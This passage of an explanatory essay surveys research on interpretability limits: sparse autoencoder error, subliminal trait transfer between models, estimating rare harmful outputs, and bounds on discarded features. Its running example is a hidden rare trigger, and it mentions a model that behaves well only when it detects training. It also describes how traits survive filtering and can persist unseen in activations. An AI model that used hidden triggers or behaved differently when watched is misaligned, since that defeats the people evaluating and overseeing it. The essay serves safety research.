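A model that answers a billion prompts a day would receive the phrase about a thousand times a day. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that inputs can change after training, especially if someone chooses them to cause harm. An attacker who knows the phrase can use it in every prompt. If half of all inputs contained it, T would have an entropy of 1 bit, about 47,000 times as much as before, with no change to the network. Wu and Hilton's most difficult case is a model that looks for signs that it is in training and behaves well only when it finds them.

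### The remainder of a sparse autoencoder

The trigger is an invented example, but researchers have measured what some real simplifications leave out. The remainder of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the difference between the original activations and the SAE's reconstruction of them. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this remainder in 329 SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 language models in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*.

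A linear map from the activations predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the remainder, which suggests that the SAEs mostly failed to learn some large groups of directions. The part that no linear map could predict, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as SAEs grew wider with the same number of active features. Wider and narrower SAEs also had their largest errors on mostly the same tokens. Making SAEs wider may therefore never be enough to remove the nonlinear error.

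They tested whether the remainder affects behaviour by running Gemma 2 9B with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the layer 20 activations, then adding back either the linear or the nonlinear part of the remainder. Each part reduced the loss caused by the substitution roughly in proportion to its size, so the nonlinear part also affects the model's behaviour.

SAE errors are not unusually harmful. Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that they raise the loss more than random changes of the same size, but Engels and colleagues recount later work which found that this gap disappears if the random changes point along the difference between two real activations.

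The usual score for SAEs, the share of variance explained, can also hide how large the remainder is. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs for the model Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96% of the variance in activations. Nearly all of that variance lies along a single direction, which the SAEs reconstruct almost perfectly, but they leave 33% of the variance in all other directions unexplained. If the dominant direction has a share w of the variance, the score understates the error in the other directions by a factor of about 1/(1 − w), roughly 890 here.

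Lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a better account of behaviour. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six sparse autoencoders at one point in Gemma-3 1B on three tasks. Reconstruction error was almost uncorrelated with errors in the sign of the features' combined effects, with correlations between −0.11 and −0.01.

None of these experiments tested for rare triggers, but SAEs would probably miss one because of how they are trained. If the trigger feature has a strength of 10 when active, leaving it out adds only 0.0001 to the average squared error. An SAE can also miss a signal that is common but spread thinly over many directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves that when an SAE can use only a fixed number of features at a time, the share it recovers of an evenly spread signal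 tends to zero as the number of directions grows.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A detail can also matter because it adds up over many examples, even if each example reveals almost nothing. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a case of this, which they named subliminal learning. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. After filtering out any reference to owls, they fine-tuned a second copy of the model, the student, on the numbers. Gisler, He and Qiu recount in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) that such students named owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model.

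Gisler and colleagues tested whether a teacher model can pass a trait to a student model through ordinary sentences whose meaning is fixed. A teacher with a preference for dolphins paraphrased 1,000 sentences about other subjects, and a separate model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Students trained on the remaining paraphrases chose dolphins 19 points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The difference was still 18 points when the sentences contained insults about dolphins. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals tested, dolphins and eagles.

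If the relevance variable Y is the meaning of a sentence, the choice between two faithful paraphrases is irrelevant by definition, and an ideal bottleneck would discard it. In this experiment, however, that choice carried information about the teacher's preference.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the instruction to love an animal acts much like adding one fixed vector to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. When they reset the student's activations along that direction to those of the original model, more than half of the trait disappeared. The vector's effect on numbers is specific to the model, which would explain why traits usually don't pass between different models in this way.

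Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, connect the effect to Fisher information. In their experiments, the teacher's trait is a known vector and the student learns only a vector of its own. Consider a direction whose Fisher information on the number task is λ. After k training steps of size η, the student has recovered approximately a fraction

1 − (1 − ηλ)^k

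of the teacher's component in that direction. If ηλ is 0.01, 100 steps recover 63%, but if it is 0.0001, they recover only 1%. After 10,000 steps, the fractions are almost 100% and 63%. Training therefore recovers the sloppy directions last, but does recover them.

Chen and colleagues confirmed this order on Qwen2.5-7B with only 500 number sequences. They trained the student on the teacher's probability for every token, and after 10,000 steps it had recovered 99% of the trait in the stiffest group of directions and 77% in the sloppiest. When they trained students on only the sampled tokens, random variation in the samples obscured the sloppy directions, and even tens of thousands of sequences gave a worse match.

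The sloppy directions also affected the trait. A single training step, which mostly recovers the stiff directions, gave a vector that produced the trait only weakly, even when scaled to the teacher's length. A Fisher matrix computed on numbers therefore gives a low rank to directions that affect answers about animals.

### How robust is subliminal learning?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is fragile. LoRA reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by training only a low-rank addition to each weight matrix. When the researchers trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. In one setting, a student model's answers included "wolf" 50% of the time with the system prompt used in training and 13% without it, compared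 with 9% for the original model.

Blank and colleagues also found that traits transferred only under low-rank training, but they still regard learning a vector as the mechanism. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports transfer in all eight of its new fine-tuning tasks. It also used LoRA, a low-rank method, so its results show that the effect occurs with many kinds of data but don't answer the objection that transfer depends on low-rank training.

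A trait that disappears from a model's answers may still be present in its activations. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model to prefer owls and trained a fresh copy on numbers it generated. They then trained another fresh copy on that student's numbers, and so on for ten generations. The share of answers that mentioned owls fell from 100% for the teachers to 56% in the first generation and 21% in the tenth. Without the usual system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its activations were still shifted in the owl direction on every test question. Adding a tenth-generation student's usual shift to the original model's activations made that model mention owls even without the system prompt.

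Two of the three chains came from teachers chosen because much of their data passed the filter, so other chains may decay at different rates. Still, whether the trait counts as gone depends on which observable is measured. A test of answers given without the system prompt would not have detected it at all.

Removing the responsible training examples is also difficult. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) concludes that scoring each example's influence is not a reliable way to filter them out.

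### Giving rare inputs more weight

Researchers have several ways to avoid relying on the ordinary average. They differ in what the user has to know in advance.

| Method | What the user supplies | What it can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Examples of the rare inputs | Good average performance on the reweighted inputs |
| Random sampling | An input distribution and a test for the bad output | An upper limit on the output's probability, with a stated confidence |
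| Faster estimates of rare outputs | The same | An estimate, usually without an upper limit |
| Susceptibility | Examples of a shift in the data | The initial response to a small shift in the training data |
| Worst-case bound | An observable, a tolerance and a set of allowed changes | A limit on the effect of every allowed change, if someone can prove it |

Reweighting changes the distribution but keeps the definition of relevance. If the phrase appears in 1% of inputs instead of one in a million, T can carry 0.081 bits, and storing the phrase's direction saves more bits than it uses after about 6,100 inputs.

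*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) trains specialized SAEs with a tilted loss, which gives extra weight to the examples with the largest errors. The tilted loss is

(1/t) ln⟨e^(tℓ)⟩,

where ℓ is the loss on one example, the brackets denote an average, and t sets the strength of the tilt. Suppose the loss is 1 on ordinary inputs and 10 on inputs with the phrase. The ordinary average is 1.00001, but the tilted loss is 3.1 at t = 2 and 7.2 at t = 5. The SAEs then find more of the rare concepts, although their features give less precise control. If the phrase never appears in the training data, the tilted loss is 1 for every t.

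Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a narrower domain still leaves some reconstruction error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that SAEs trained on clinical text had smaller errors on that text than general-purpose SAEs, but a larger share of the remaining error was nonlinear.

### Estimating the probability of a rare output

Another approach specifies the harmful output instead of the trigger. If three million random inputs produce no harmful answer, we can be 95% confident that the probability of a harmful answer is below one in a million. Lowering that bound to one in a billion takes three billion inputs.

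Wu and Hilton looked for estimates that take less computation. They used small transformers with one to four layers and asked how often a chosen token would be the model's top prediction. They measured the true probabilities, between one in a billion and one in 100,000, by running about 4.3 billion inputs. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, q, under which the rare output is more common. Each sampled input that triggers the output counts as p(x)/q(x), where p is the original distribution. For example, a triggering input that q makes 10,000 times as likely counts as 1/10,000. The estimate is correct on average, but it is zero if none of the sampled inputs triggers the output.

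Wu and Hilton's main alternative doesn't require finding such an input. It splits each final activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines parts from different inputs, so 65,536 activations could yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones. It then counts how many of these would produce the token. This works well only if the two parts are nearly independent, not just uncorrelated.

Importance sampling was more accurate overall, and both methods did better than random sampling with the same number of runs. Wu and Hilton still see a use for methods that don't search for inputs. For example, if a model computes a cryptographic hash, finding an input that gives a particular result is infeasible, but estimating how often that result occurs is easy. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate is also essentially the same as adversarial training, which finds bad inputs and trains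 on them. Estimates that don't depend on search could offer new ways to make bad outputs less likely.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, retested these methods on the same models. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombination method tended to overestimate. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which someone assessing a deployed model would not know.

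Parulekar and Liu propose a method that breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be split into six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. The method samples artificial activations from a distribution fitted to real ones, so its estimate can be wrong if the fit is poor in the tails. It was less biased than the recombination method, but its errors varied more from token to token.

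The best method depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Wu and Hilton score an estimate s of a true probability p by p/s − ln(p/s) − 1, which gives a penalty of 6.7 to an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 to one ten times too high. The recombination method did better than the new one under this rule because it mostly overestimated. Overestimates are also safer when the output is dangerous, but a method that tends to overestimate can still underestimate in some cases.

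These experiments covered single tokens and inputs whose tokens were drawn independently. A harmful plan carried out over many steps would be much harder to specify and estimate.

### Response to a shift in the data

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, measure how parts of a network respond to a change in the training data. They mix a small fraction h of new data, such as legal text, into the original data. The susceptibility of an observable φ is the rate at which its average changes with h, starting from h = 0. Up to a constant factor, it equals

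χ = −Cov(φ, L′ − L),

where L and L′ are the losses on the original and the new data. The covariance is over weights that wander near their trained values, as in estimates of the local learning coefficient. For φ, they use the rise in loss when only the weights of one component vary, such as those of an attention head.

The new data have their own average loss, L′, which weights a pattern by how common it is in the new data, not in the original data. If every new example contains the trigger phrase, the factor of one in a million disappears.

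Baker and colleagues tested the method on a transformer with 3 million parameters, where the susceptibilities separated the attention heads that continue repeated sequences from the others. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) applied the method to Pythia-14M and found clusters for hundreds of patterns in language, mathematics and code.

A susceptibility describes only the first-order response to a small shift, so it doesn't bound the effect of a large one. It also describes how the weights would respond to different training data, whereas the trigger is dangerous because a network with fixed weights responds to it. And the user still needs examples that contain the phrase.

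### A bound on everything discarded

A worst-case bound, which Greenspan and colleagues want from any coarse-graining of a network, wouldn't require the user to know the phrase. Let c be the features that the method keeps, f those it discards, and ε the tolerance for an observable O. The method has separation of scales if, with c fixed, no allowed change from f to f′ can move the observable by more than ε:

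|O(c, f) − O(c, f′)| ≤ ε.

Greenspan and colleagues want the bound to cover potentially catastrophic but very unlikely changes, though they consider a weaker, probabilistic version more achievable. The difference between the two versions matters a lot if, for example, O is the probability of a harmful answer and activating the trigger feature, which the method has discarded, raises O from 0 to 1.

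| Requirement | Effect of the trigger | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Average change of at most 0.01 | 0.000001 | Yes |
| Change of at most 0.01 on 99.999% of inputs | Larger change on 0.0001% of inputs | Yes |
| Change of at most 0.01 on every input | 1 | No |

Only the last requirement rules out discarding the trigger. To do the same, a probabilistic bound would have to allow exceptions on fewer than one input in a million, and it would hold only for the input distribution used to derive it.

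Greenspan and colleagues hope to derive bounds from a form of conditional independence, in which the fine details give no further information about the observable once the coarse features are known. In physics, this independence often follows from short-range interactions, but interactions in transformers are not restricted to short range. Testing for conditional independence with mutual information would also bring back the original problem, because the trigger could add at most 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ bits.

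The most obvious strict bound multiplies the largest factors by which each layer can amplify a change. If that factor is 2 in each of 30 layers, the product is about a billion, so even a tiny discarded feature could in principle have an enormous effect. A useful bound requires showing that the particular network can't amplify changes this much.

Greenspan and colleagues list four possible explanations if discarding small-scale components damages performance or changes the observables:

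- The method orders features along the wrong scale.
- The cutoff doesn't match the resolution at which features appear.
- The measure of relevance doesn't match the detail that the computation needs.
- The method has discarded a dangerously irrelevant feature, which shrinks but still matters.

The last of these corresponds to the quartic coupling in a magnet above four dimensions. As with that coupling, whether it is dangerous to drop can depend on the observable. A feature might be safe to drop if O is the average loss but dangerous if O is the rate of harmful answers. Greenspan and colleagues therefore stress the choice of observables.

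The list of four explanations helps only after someone has noticed the damage, and discarding the trigger feature causes no visible damage if no test input contains the phrase. Greenspan and colleagues also suggest perturbing the discarded directions and checking that the observables barely change, which would work if the perturbations activated the feature. Random perturbations might not activate it, just as random ablations missed the damaging combinations that an optimizer found in the parameter decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues.

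The damage from those combinations and the loss added by SAE remainders show that current tools don't achieve separation of scales. These results are evidence against particular decompositions, but a better one may exist.

Greenspan and colleagues present a research programme, not a theorem about trained networks. They expect rigorous bounds first in toy models and under restricted conditions. They acknowledge that the bounds may weaken in realistic settings, that the methods may need too much computation for the largest models, and that guarantees may be impossible in some cases. They would start with a toy model trained on data with a known hierarchy of features. Researchers could plant a rare trigger in such a model and check whether a proposed bound accounts for it.
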